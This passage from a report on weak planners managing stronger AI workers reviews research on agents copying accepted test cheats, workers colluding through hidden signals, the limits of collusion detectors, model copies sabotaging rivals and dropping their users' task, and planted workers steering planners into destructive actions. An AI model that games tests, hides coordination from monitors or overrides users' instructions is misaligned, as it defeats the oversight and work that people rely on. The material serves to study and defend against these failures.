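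These agents were peers working on the same problem, with no planner to assign tasks or choose between plans. They spread a forbidden shortcut rather than a preference for a plan. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the 17 experiments, and 14 of the 17 used only GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

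The experiments most closely resemble a planner-worker system in which workers read a shared file recording which work the planner accepted. The planner's approval would then serve as the "accepted" label. If a weak planner approved the test worker's shortcut because it could not recognise it, later workers might treat the shortcut as permitted, even if each started with a fresh conversation. Vaid found that agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. Replacing workers therefore removes most of the habit they carry in their own conversations, but the shared file may still influence their replacements.

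Agents also learned from a common workspace in a real attack in 2026. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, they became more capable by using methods that other agents had posted on a message board. The foundation knew of no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop the group. Sakana AI's "orchestration collapse", in which later workers follow the path set by the first, is a milder example of agents' work influencing other agents.

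### Hidden signals

Motwani and colleagues define secret collusion as collusion through hidden channels that look like ordinary communication. Hiding one message inside another is called steganography. In a planner-worker system, one worker's report might contain a signal that the planner misses but another worker later reads.

Motwani and colleagues show how a worker's rewards could favour this without any intention to deceive. Suppose the reward combines a main goal, worth 1 point if the rewrite goes ahead, with a rule-breaking penalty of 2 points if graders catch the worker colluding. Compared with honest work, open collusion earns 1 − 2 = −1 and undetected collusion earns +1. If graders catch hidden collusion with probability p, its expected gain is 1 − 2p, which is positive whenever p is below one half. Training on such rewards could teach workers to hide their coordination rather than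 stop coordinating.

Besides a motive, the workers would need a channel between them and a shared code for the signals. They would have to settle on the code without discussing it openly. This may be easier for copies of one model, since the same training could lead them to the same choice. The signals could be short, because telling another worker which of two plans to favour takes one bit, and Chu estimates that ordinary text between agents has room for several bits per token.

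A weak planner is badly placed to notice signals that workers hide in their reports. To recognise an odd phrase as a signal, it would need to know roughly what a strong worker would have written innocently. It also sees only a few short reports, and it could pass a signal on by quoting one worker's report to another. Paraphrasing the report first may not remove the signal, which can lie in the choice of content as well as in the wording. In Motwani and colleagues' tests of 2024 models, the ability to hide messages was still limited, but it grew with capability and outpaced the ability of equally capable overseers to detect them. A planner weaker than its workers would presumably be worse at detecting them.

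Auditors have had some success with specialised tools. Colosseum tests for statistical dependence between agents' behaviour over time. NARCBench is a benchmark for detectors that use a model's internal activity instead of its text. These detectors perfectly separated colluding from innocent agents on the kinds of collusion they were trained on (a score of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance). Chu reports that Colosseum works only against known schemes and that NARCBench's detectors are much less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

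A further obstacle, Ghanem points out, is that one organisation cannot inspect the internal activity of models that another runs. Developers whose workers are closed commercial models are usually in this position. There is also a theoretical limit for an auditor who sees only messages, tool calls and timings. The less hidden information agents send, the closer their messages stay to innocent ones, and below some rate no such auditor can do better than chance. A one-bit signal in a week-long project would be a very low rate. Ghanem has designed an experiment to find the rate at which detection falls to chance for agents that use tools.

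The research on hidden signals consists mostly of experiments designed to produce or detect them, so it shows that models can use such signals, not that workers commonly do. Shared errors and imitation require much less of the workers than hidden signals do, so a developer who sees suspicious agreement has reason to investigate those causes first.

### Whether strong workers would act as one

The AI researchers Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether people can rely on several highly capable systems to keep one another honest. Drexler's 2022 essay *Applying superintelligence without collusion* argues that designers can prevent such systems from colluding by making them diverse and giving them separate tasks and opposed roles. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts part of a 2019 report, lists conditions that help or hinder collusion. The last column of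 this table applies them to a typical planner with workers:

| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Planner with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Often few per decision |
| Effect of one defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless complete | Depends on whether the planner heeds one dissenter |
| Similarity | Shared history and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Often copies of one model |
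| Communication | Free | Limited | Limited, unless workers share files |
| Decisions | Repeated and observable | Single, hard to observe | Repeated for the project, often single for a worker |
| Knowledge of the situation | Common to all | Not shared | Depends on the instructions |

Drexler adds that the conditions in the third column are often good engineering anyway. Developers already have reasons to seek competing proposals, use varied critics and limit who communicates with whom. Any one critic might expose a deceptive proposal, so the colluders would need every critic to cooperate.

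Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and not with humanity. They could do so without exchanging messages, because each could predict how the others reason, and would cooperate if it expected them to do the same. Humans could not take part, since they cannot reason reliably about how such systems work. On this view, a designer who sets the systems against one another is relying on them not to find a bargain that benefits them all.

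Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree partly about whether workers in opposed roles can still gain by colluding. Suppose a proposer earns 1 point if the planner accepts its plan, and a critic earns 1 if the planner rejects it. Two workers take turns in these roles, and both of their plans are bad. If each criticises the other honestly, each earns 1 point in total, as critic. If both keep quiet, each also earns 1, as proposer, so colluding gains them nothing. Now suppose that every accepted plan also gives both workers a small benefit b, perhaps because it creates more work for models like them. Silence now earns each of them 1 + 2b, which is more than honesty earns, however small b is. Yudkowsky has argued that only exactly opposed goals would remove such gains, and that current training cannot set goals that precisely. Drexler's answer would be to remove the opportunity to collude by having the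 two workers meet only once, so that neither can reward the other for keeping quiet.

Existing experiments fit Drexler's conditions fairly well. He expects collusion when agents are few, similar and able to watch one another over repeated rounds, as the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game were. Vaid's results give mixed support for using different models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to copy cheats that GPT-5.6 Luna copied almost every time, but several other models copied them too, so using different models does not guarantee a dissenter. Once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, an honest warning did not stop most agents.

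The best evidence on opposed aims comes from another Anthropic experiment. Three copies of one model each had instructions to convert the same program into a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. All the models tested began to sabotage their rivals, for example by locking them out of their accounts. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled, whereas 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the copies held a contest between the three versions of the program, and the losers gave up the task their users had set.

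That result supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, because a more capable model reached agreements that overrode the opposed instructions. But the agents were copies, could communicate and had hours to bargain. Many of the truces also involved explaining the conflict and asking a human to intervene, which doesn't look like cooperation against people. Capable models did not always cooperate. Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do best as a group if they all cooperate, Anthropic's agents all betrayed one another at the same time even though they could talk.

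None of these systems is a superintelligence, so the experiments cannot settle what one would do. Yudkowsky has accepted that designers might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but doubts that such systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler thinks they could, by doing bounded tasks such as engineering design and testing plans for weaknesses. A company choosing between repair and rewrite does not face those stakes, and today's workers are much closer to the systems that both men think designers could keep from cooperating.

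In Drexler's design, humans choose the plan, with competing AI systems advising them about problems and options. A weak planner lacks this safeguard. In the payment example, a small model chooses the plan. If a fourth worker reported that one module caused nearly all the failures, the other three workers' collusion or shared error would come to light only if the planner understood why the fourth report mattered more than theirs.

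## How planners decide when reports conflict

Suppose the test worker in the payment example recommends a rewrite, and another worker recommends repair instead, saying that one module causes nearly all the failures. The planner has formal authority to choose, but it has real authority only if it can tell which worker is right.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who can approve one of several projects or none. At first the projects look alike to both her and her subordinate. The superior learns their value with probability E, and the subordinate does with probability e. An informed superior picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, she approves nothing, because some projects are bad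 enough to make a blind choice worse than none.

If the planner can judge the plans with probability E and the worker can with probability e, the worker decides in (1 − E)e of cases. Suppose the planner understands the payment program well enough to judge the plans 30 percent of the time, and the worker does 90 percent of the time. The planner then decides in 30 percent of cases and the worker in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent, even though the planner has formal authority in all of them.

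Rubber-stamping is sensible in this model. Let B be the value to the superior of her favourite project, and αB the value she expects from the subordinate's favourite. Approving his proposal earns her αB on average, while refusing it earns nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she expects

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Being informed is therefore worth (1 − αe)B more to her than relying on the subordinate. With e = 0.9, that is 0.55B if α is 0.5, but only 0.19B if α is 0.9. She will investigate less if the subordinate is well informed or if she thinks their aims are close. Similarly, a planner that assumes its workers mean well has little reason to check their reports.

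Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior investigates less when she has many subordinates or little time. A planner with dozens of parallel workers may have both problems. A subordinate whose aims differ from hers may hold back information that would make her research easier, since an informed superior can overrule him. A worker aiming for a rewrite, for example, would be more likely to get one if it left out the list of failures by module.

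### When deferring pays

A simple calculation shows how much bad advice a weak planner should tolerate. Suppose it picks the right plan 70 percent of the time on its own, and an honest worker recommends the right plan 95 percent of the time. A share s of reports is slanted and always leads to the wrong plan. A planner that follows every report is right in 0.95(1 − s) of cases, which beats 0.70 if

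s < 1 − 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.26.

The weak planner does better by deferring to its workers' reports even if a quarter of them mislead it. A stronger planner that is right 90 percent of the time on its own should stop deferring once about 5 percent of reports mislead it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found the same pattern in tests of twelve models. Identical outside evidence could improve a weaker model's answers and make a stronger model's worse.

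This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that an ordinary wrong plan costs 1 unit, but following a slanted report costs L, perhaps because the plan destroys the company's payment records. If 1 percent of reports are slanted, a planner that always defers loses on average

0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01L ≈ 0.05 + 0.01L.

A planner that decides alone loses 0.30 if all its mistakes are ordinary. Deferring is worse once L exceeds about 25. The deferring planner would still be right 94 percent of the time, so the problem would not show up in its success rate. If one report in a thousand were slanted, deferring would be worse once the loss exceeded about 250 units. A weak planner may also cause disasters when it decides alone, and the comparison then depends on how much deferring adds to that risk.

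The case for rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's model has the same limit. The superior can safely approve because even a project she would not have chosen does her no harm. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would lose her money. An uninformed superior should then approve a proposal only if the subordinate gives her verifiable evidence that it is not the harmful one. A planner could likewise let its workers choose between repair and rewrite, but require proof of a working backup before any of them touches the payment records.

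### Changing course after an objection

A planner can also follow one worker and reconsider only if another objects. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, work out when this helps on yes-or-no questions. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the rate at which the model reverses right answers, and b the rate at which it reverses wrong ones. Reconsidering changes accuracy by

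(1 − a)b − ah,

which is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A planner that is right 70 percent of the time must reverse its wrong choices more than 2.3 times as often as its right ones. If following good workers has raised its accuracy to 95 percent, the ratio must exceed 19.

Tang and Lin gave five models 1,989 questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model answered, another assistant, described as a specialist, gave the opposite answer without any reasons. Accuracy fell for all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. Nearly all the commercial models, including newer ones in a smaller test, reversed wrong answers only 1.1 to 2.9 times as often as right ones, but they needed to do so roughly 5 to 9 times as often to keep accuracy from falling. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8 in the smaller test, whose accuracy did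 not fall.

The assistant in this experiment contradicted every answer, right or wrong, so its objections contained no information. A worker's objection usually has some evidence behind it, so a planner should take it more seriously. Still, most of the models in the experiment were poor at telling good objections from bad ones, even when given the relevant text.

Calling an assistant a "specialist" affected how often models abandoned their answers when it disagreed. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9 percent of its correct answers when the assistant was described as a specialist, compared with 10.0 percent when it had no description. When both versions of the assistant gave the same short argument, the label still raised reversals by 4 to 6 points in three commercial models and by about 2 points across four newer ones. But Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed fewer answers and was more accurate when the objection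 came from a specialist. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models received conflicting advice from a human and another language model. Those that changed their answers tended to side with the human if the human was labelled an expert, but with the other model if the human was labelled a friend.

A planner may also fail to use a check it can perform. Kawada and Kellis tested whether models could recognise a proposed answer as wrong and, separately, whether they adopted that answer when solving the problem. On one set of logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. A planner might therefore spot the flaw in a recommendation to rewrite if asked whether the argument was sound, yet follow the recommendation when deciding what to do next.

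### One risky worker among four

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents TrustFork, the largest test of planners with conflicting reports. The benchmark has 1,890 tasks based on 30 scenarios, such as freeing disk space with a cleaning tool that contains a destructive script. In each task, a planner manages four workers and cannot inspect or change any files itself. One worker has secret instructions to ignore the danger, carry out the attack or seek more control over the work. The other three serve the user. Mao and colleagues tested 16 combinations of eight planners and three harnesses, the programs that run agents and carry messages between them. Another model graded the 27,826 valid runs.

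When another worker's evidence contradicted the risky response, planners still acted on that response in 72.0 percent of cases on average across the 16 systems, with rates ranging from 48.0 to 100 percent. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs in which this happened, under 3 percent of the total. They do not say how many contradicted runs each system had, so the most extreme rates may rest on few cases.

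Among the eight planners that ran in one harness, OpenCode, requiring a planner to consult all four workers, instead of letting it choose how many, cut adoption of unsafe recommendations from 63.8 to 33.5 percent. But the share of tasks in which the danger spread fell by only five points, from 28.6 percent. The extra reports often supported the risky response. Evidence against it rose from 16.2 to 35.2 percent of tasks, and evidence for it rose from 39.0 to 64.5 percent.

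When planners consulted all four workers and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0 percent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0 percent. Many of the remaining tasks still ended without harm, since the danger spread in only about a quarter of cases. Planners seem to have avoided some of the harm without relying on the safer response.

The danger spread in 13.4 percent of tasks when the planner corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5 percent when it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1 percent of cases. In the payment example, an objection is of little use if it arrives after the planner has ordered the old records deleted.

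Even with all four workers consulted, 48.8 percent of tasks produced no evidence against any response. Sometimes the planner received no objection because of the harness. In one OpenClaw run, a worker began inspecting a malicious archive, but a usage limit kept its findings from reaching the planner. Another worker installed the archive, and the planner accepted the installation after checking only that the files existed.

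### Labels and three defences

The planners in TrustFork could usually see a label for each worker that gave, depending on the task, its model, its tier ("frontier" or "efficient"), or whether it belonged to the planner's own model family. When Mao and colleagues reversed the family labels, the share of tasks in which the planner obtained the risky response rose from 25.9 to 74.6 percent. The share in which that response controlled what the system did rose much less, from 18.1 to 25.3 percent. When they reversed the tier labels, planners consulted the risky worker first in 33.9 percent of tasks, up from 12.3 percent.

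Even after contradicting evidence had arrived, swapping the model names of two workers raised planners' adoption of the risky response from 58.0 to 69.9 percent. The names may not explain all of this effect. In the paper's side-by-side examples, the models behind the names changed too, so planners may partly have been reacting to different reports.

Corrections also seemed less effective when they came from a worker in the planner's own model family. Planners still preferred the risky response in 24.0 percent of tasks when the correction came from the same family, and in 3.3 percent when it came from another family. The comparison is uneven, because the risky worker had been consulted first in 61.2 percent of the same-family cases and 23.6 percent of the others.

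Mao and colleagues then tried three defences with one planner, Minimax-M3. Anonymising replaced the workers' identities with neutral letters. Attesting kept the identities and certified that they were genuine. Verifying blocked each change to the files until the worker had made a fresh, read-only check. The table gives two of the eight measures, each scored from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. "Failure to revise" means keeping the same workers in charge despite new evidence.

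| Defence | Failure to revise (OpenCode / OpenClaw / Pi) | Final harm (OpenCode / OpenClaw / Pi) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 / 25.5 / 13.8 | 17.6 / 16.7 / 20.6 |
| Anonymise | 12.8 / 21.7 / 10.9 | 18.1 / 14.4 / 22.1 |
| Attest | 16.0 / 25.9 / 12.4 | 24.1 / 16.9 / 23.4 |
| Verify | 11.9 / 27.7 / 12.9 | 17.3 / 17.7 / 21.6 |

Anonymising was the most consistent defence, improving 20 of the 24 scores, but final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Attesting increased final harm in all three. A certificate proves which model wrote a report, but that model can still give bad advice. Verifying improved most scores in OpenCode and Pi but worsened most in OpenClaw, where a safer response reached the planner in only 20.0 percent of tasks. It also increased the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

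### Weaker and stronger planners

TrustFork includes a stronger and a weaker planner from each model family, which gives eight comparisons within the same family and harness. Each cell in this table lists the stronger planner's score first. The last column is the percentage of contradicted cases in which the planner acted on the risky response.

| Planners and harness | Failure to revise | Final harm | Followed contradicted advice |
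|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol / Luna, OpenCode | 9.3 / 14.7 | 20.5 / 27.6 | 48.6 / 75.1 |
| Kimi K3 / K2.6, OpenCode | 13.3 / 16.4 | 12.6 / 13.6 | 92.0 / 100.0 |
| GLM-5.2 / 4.7, OpenCode | 13.8 / 36.6 | 17.9 / 34.3 | 77.0 / 86.1 |
| Minimax-M3 / M2.5, OpenCode | 14.0 / 37.8 | 17.6 / 31.3 | 77.7 / 76.0 |
| GLM-5.2 / 4.7, OpenClaw | 9.1 / 40.2 | 13.4 / 36.5 | 66.7 / 57.7 |
| Minimax-M3 / M2.5, OpenClaw | 25.5 / 49.7 | 16.7 / 42.0 | 48.0 / 90.9 |
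| GPT-5.6 Sol / Luna, Pi | 8.6 / 12.2 | 17.1 / 23.9 | 55.4 / 53.1 |
| Minimax-M3 / M2.5, Pi | 13.8 / 43.2 | 20.6 / 33.2 | 65.3 / 83.1 |

In all eight pairs, the weaker planner ended with more harm and more often failed to revise, but it followed contradicted advice more often in only five pairs. Strong planners also followed contradicted advice frequently. Kimi K3 ended with the least harm of any system, yet it acted on the risky response in 92.0 percent of contradicted cases.

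The weaker planners may also have received worse reports. In seven of the eight pairs, their workers' responses scored as riskier. The exception is the GPT pair in OpenCode, where Luna received slightly safer responses than Sol but still ended with more harm. That pair gives the clearest sign that the weaker planner itself contributed to the harm.

TrustFork includes weak planners with strong workers but doesn't measure the effect of this pairing separately. Each task uses one of four worker pools, two of which draw on the tier opposite the planner's. In those two pools, a weak planner manages either four copies of its stronger sibling or that sibling and three strong models from other families. Mao and colleagues combine all four pools when they report harm and failure to revise, so each weak planner's score mixes runs with strong and weak workers.

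In one published run, the planner handled a conflict between reports badly. GPT-5.6 Luna was managing two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on a task to document a code-commenting add-on without changing its behaviour. The add-on contained hidden instructions that could hijack an AI using it. Luna had Sol edit the files and Kimi K3 review the result. Kimi K3 warned that the hidden instructions were still active. Luna sent the warning back to Sol, which left the instructions in place, and the system reported the add-on as verified. The request not to change the add-on's behaviour partly excuses leaving the instructions alone, but Luna had still asked Sol to settle a dispute about Sol's own work.

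The researchers supplied the risky goals in TrustFork, so the results show how planners respond to a bad worker but not how often workers turn bad on their own. The danger spread almost as often when the worker merely ignored the risk (26.2 percent of tasks) as when it pursued the attack (29.2 percent). Most of the harms were security failures, such as deleted files, which a planner might recognise more easily than a poor choice between repair and rewrite.

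### Contradictions that the agent never draws

An agent can have all the facts that make up a contradiction and never put them together. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "undrawn conclusion", one of 20 kinds of failure identified in more than 2,500 runs. In one negotiation, a seller's agent raised the price of a contract by $8,450 in return for terms that its own notes valued at $6,550 to $10,350 for the customer. The agent never subtracted the low estimate from the price increase, which would have shown that the customer might end up $1,900 worse off.

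A planner could make a poor decision even with two accurate reports. Suppose the test worker states that 27 of the 31 failures are in the date module, and the cost worker lists repair of that module at $30,000 and a new program at $400,000. Together, the reports show that $30,000 would fix most of the failures. But the planner may still order the new program if it reads the first report only as evidence that the program is faulty and the second only as a list of prices.

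In other runs, agents noticed a contradiction but did not act on it. One agent investigating a break-in learned that its colleague had isolated the wrong computer, and objected. After the colleague refused to change course, the agent entered the wrong computer in the official field of its own report, even though its written account named the right one. In a payment dispute, an agent noticed that the buyer's and seller's tracking numbers differed, but it accepted the seller's unsupported statement about the delivery address and withheld the refund the buyer was due.

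Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents returning to a source to test another agent's factual claim only where the procedure required it, although some agents repeated calculations. The agents worked for different people or organisations, sometimes with opposed interests, and had no common planner. The researchers used automated tagging to find many of the failures and make no claim about how common each kind is.

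A similar failure occurs in systems that do have a planner. In *PARSER* (2026), a lead agent questions several workers, each of which reads a different part of a long text. In one example, the lead agent accepted a short, direct and wrong answer from one worker even though another had supplied evidence against it. *PARSER* attributes the mistake to the lead agent's inability to see the passage behind the answer. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) sensibly tells an agent that combines several attempts at a task to resolve such conflicts by trusting what the tools returned over what each agent concluded from it, and by weighing the evidence rather than counting how many attempts agree. That agent can look up the tool results, but a planner that receives only one-page reports would have to ask for them first.

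## Whether a weak planner limits the whole system

The weakest link in a system can mean the part whose improvement would most raise the system's results or the part whose failure would do the most harm, and these may be different parts. For example, a company that upgrades its worker models because they limit its results may keep a planner that could do far more damage.

### A simple product

Suppose a project succeeds only if the planner chooses a sound plan and the workers carry it out properly. If the planner succeeds 60 percent of the time and the workers succeed 90 percent of the time, the project succeeds in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 percent of cases. Improving the planner to 80 percent would raise this to 72 percent, while perfect workers would raise it only to 60 percent. The planner limits the results here because each percentage point gained in planning adds 0.9 points to the project's success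 rate, compared with 0.6 for each point gained in execution.

The product assumes that a bad plan always fails, but good workers sometimes repair one. In the payment example, a worker assigned to rewrite a module might find that a ten-line fix is enough. Let p be the chance of a sound plan, e the chance that the workers carry out a sound plan properly, and r the chance that they rescue a bad one. The project then succeeds with probability

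pe + (1 − p)r.

If workers rescue 40 percent of bad plans (r = 0.4), the original system succeeds 70 percent of the time instead of 54. The better planner raises this to 80 percent, a gain of 10 points instead of 18. With the original planner, workers that always carried out sound plans and rescued 60 percent of bad ones would raise success to 84 percent, more than the better planner does.

Rui Liu's *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) describes ManagerWorker, a system in which one model plans how to fix a bug and another edits the code. In one run, the worker noticed that the fix needed a parameter missing from the plan and added it. In another run with the same settings, the worker missed it and the fix failed.

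Giving workers more freedom does not reliably help them rescue a bad plan. On 50 bugs, workers that had to follow the plan exactly fixed 26, and workers that could use their own judgement on every attempt fixed 27. Workers fixed the most bugs, 32, when they could use their own judgement on the first attempt but then had to follow the planner's corrections. With full freedom, workers sometimes made unrelated changes or abandoned the plan. A worker that can replace a bad plan can also replace a good one, and either way it takes over some of the planner's real authority.

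The product also treats the plan as independent of the workers, although the planner bases it on their reports. Stronger workers may improve the plan by supplying better information, or make it worse by steering the planner. An experiment that swaps in stronger workers therefore measures their combined effect on the plan and its execution.

### Better workers or a better planner

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. The revised version covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, and a smaller experiment mixed strong and weak models in the same team. One planner directed three workers for up to five rounds on 100 tasks from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that requires agents to find and combine information from several websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each team got right. The all-strong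 scores are calculated from the gaps that Kim and colleagues report.

| Strong and weak model | Strong planner, weak workers | Weak planner, strong workers | All strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19 | 21 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37 | 42 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18 | 23 | 37 |

In all three families, strong workers under a weak planner scored 2 to 5 points higher than weak workers under a strong planner. But chance could easily produce differences that small on 100 tasks. Even if the two arrangements were equally good, one of them would score higher in all three families about a quarter of the time.

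Replacing the strong planner in an all-strong team with a weak one lowered the score by more than a third for the GPT and Gemini teams, but by only one point for the Claude team.

The Claude result also supports the bolder claim that a weak planner can be better than a strong one, but only under one of two possible baselines. Kim and colleagues highlight a 31 percent gain for the team with the weak Claude planner, which scored 0.42 compared with 0.32 for an all-strong team. However, their list of mixed teams implies that the all-strong team scored 0.43, and if that is the right baseline, there is no gain.

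Of the 13 mixed teams in the full experiment, the seven with a planner scored 12.6 points below all-strong teams on average. The other six decided by debate and voting instead, and scored 2 points above the all-strong average. The lowest score, 17 percent, came from a team with no weak member, a Gemini 2.5 Pro planner with GPT-5 workers. Some of the shortfall in mixed teams may therefore come from how poorly two models work together, which the simple product leaves out.

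Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, reached the opposite conclusion about which part matters more. They used only Qwen3 models, with three workers that searched the web, wrote and ran code, and read files. Their main comparison used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools. An 8-billion-parameter planner got these percentages right:

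| Planner | 1.7B workers | 8B workers | 32B workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without explicit reasoning | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| Reasons before acting | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 |

Once the planner reasoned before acting, replacing the smallest workers with the largest produced one more correct answer. A larger planner did not reliably help either. When every model reasoned, an 8-billion-parameter planner scored 24.8 percent with 8-billion-parameter workers, while a 32-billion-parameter planner scored 21.2 percent with the same workers. The study supports having the planner reason more, rather than using a larger planner.

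Worker size may have mattered little because each worker only had to answer one request with one response, while the payment program's workers investigate for an hour. Some of the planner's gains also came from delegating less. On 60 competition mathematics problems, reasoning raised the system's score from 20 to 55 percent, but the planner stopped calling its workers.

Żywot and colleagues also found cases in which workers' unintentional errors misled the planner. Without reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 44.9 percent of 198 difficult science questions correctly on its own, but 42.4 percent when it could consult workers. In some of the examples they examined, the model abandoned a correct answer because a search returned a wrong one or found nothing. Relying on reports can therefore lead a weak planner to abandon correct answers, even if no worker is biased toward a particular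 answer.

Liu's main experiment, on 200 bugs from real software projects, also favours the planner. The planner, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could only read and write text, while the worker, GPT-5-mini, had full access to the code.

| Arrangement | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 plans, GPT-5-mini works | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 works alone | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini works, Sonnet 4.6 only reviews | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini works alone | 51% |

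The strong planner raised the weak worker's success by 11 points, and most of that came from directing the work rather than reviewing it. When GPT-5-mini was both planner and worker on 50 of the bugs, it fixed 21, compared with 22 when it worked alone. That difference is too small to show that planning hurt, but the extra structure clearly didn't make up for a weak planner. According to Liu, the weak planner wrote plausible plans that sometimes named files that did not exist, and the worker used its attempts on them.

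Liu did not test a weak planner with strong workers. The results for a weak planner with a weak worker are a poor guide to how that combination would perform, because a stronger worker might have noticed that a file was missing and looked for the right one.

The three studies may disagree largely because they divided the work differently. On the web-browsing tasks, the workers did most of the searching, so their skill mattered. In the Qwen3 study, the workers did short tasks for the planner. In ManagerWorker, the planner did the hard part, working out the cause of the bug from the worker's findings. In the payment example, the workers investigate at length and the planner faces a difficult choice, so a weakness in either could limit the result.

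Sometimes delegating is itself a mistake. Kim and colleagues found that, across all nine of their models, teams with a planner scored 63 percent on financial analysis, while single agents scored 35 percent. On crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, teams with a planner scored 28 percent and single agents scored 57 percent. In one example, the team assigned separate agents to look up a recipe, check the supplies and craft the object, although only the crafting needed its own agent.

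### Small planners trained for the job

ToolOrchestra, NVIDIA's system with an 8-billion-parameter planner, has the combination missing from ManagerWorker. Su and colleagues used three benchmarks to test the planner before and after training and to compare it with GPT-5, one of the models it could call. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions, FRAMES requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service. "Ordinary tools" here means search, a code interpreter and functions such as flight lookup.

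| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B model, ordinary tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 |
| Untrained 8B planner, can also call larger models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| Trained 8B planner, can also call larger models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5, ordinary tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5 as planner, can also call other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 |

With the untrained small model in charge, the system scored about 5 points lower on each benchmark than GPT-5 did alone. Training the small model raised the score to 2 to 2.5 points above GPT-5's. A weak planner therefore need not limit the system's score, at least on tasks like these.

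Most of the small planner's success came from its workers. Access to larger models added 26 to 42 points, and training added another 6.5 to 8. The untrained planner beat GPT-5 in the same role, although GPT-5 is far more capable. Su and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5's tendency to call the weaker GPT-5-mini, while the small model mostly called GPT-5. On these benchmarks, a planner could do well just by passing the question to the best available model.

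The trained planner learned more than that. It called GPT-5 an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with 6 times before training, and cost about a third as much to run. But its results still depended on the workers. When Su and colleagues gave it a set of models that it had not used in training and that did not include GPT-5, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 37.1 to 22.0. The best of the other planners they tried with that set scored 17.8.

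Sakana AI's 7-billion-parameter Conductor averaged 77.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5, its best worker. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter version, which learned to choose the same workers but scored lower on programming problems because it wrote less useful instructions for them.

Only the recursive Conductor provides evidence about how a planner handles reports, because the non-recursive version reads none. On a set of programming tasks where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, the recursive version moved work to Claude and Gemini models and scored 40.0, compared with 37.8 for the non-recursive version. This suggests that a small planner can learn from poor results, although these were ordinary failures in which GPT-5 had not argued for its answer.

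Several successors appeared in 2026. Sakana AI reported in June that its Fugu planners outperformed the models publicly available at the time on a range of coding and science tests. *COLLATOR* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter planner that assigns work to models of 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the planner, rewarding it for good results, low cost and plans complete enough to carry out.

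### Why deference can look like skill

These scores show that small planners can get good work out of stronger models, but they do not measure whether the planners can resist steering, because nobody gave the workers a bias. When a worker makes only honest mistakes, following its advice is usually the best choice, so a planner that always follows it scores well.

Imagine two planners choosing between repair and rewrite. One follows every report. The other judges each report, rejecting half of the wrong recommendations but also 5 percent of the right ones, and takes the other plan when it rejects one. With an honest worker that is right 90 percent of the time, the planner that follows is right in 90 percent of cases. The planner that judges is right in

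0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5 percent.

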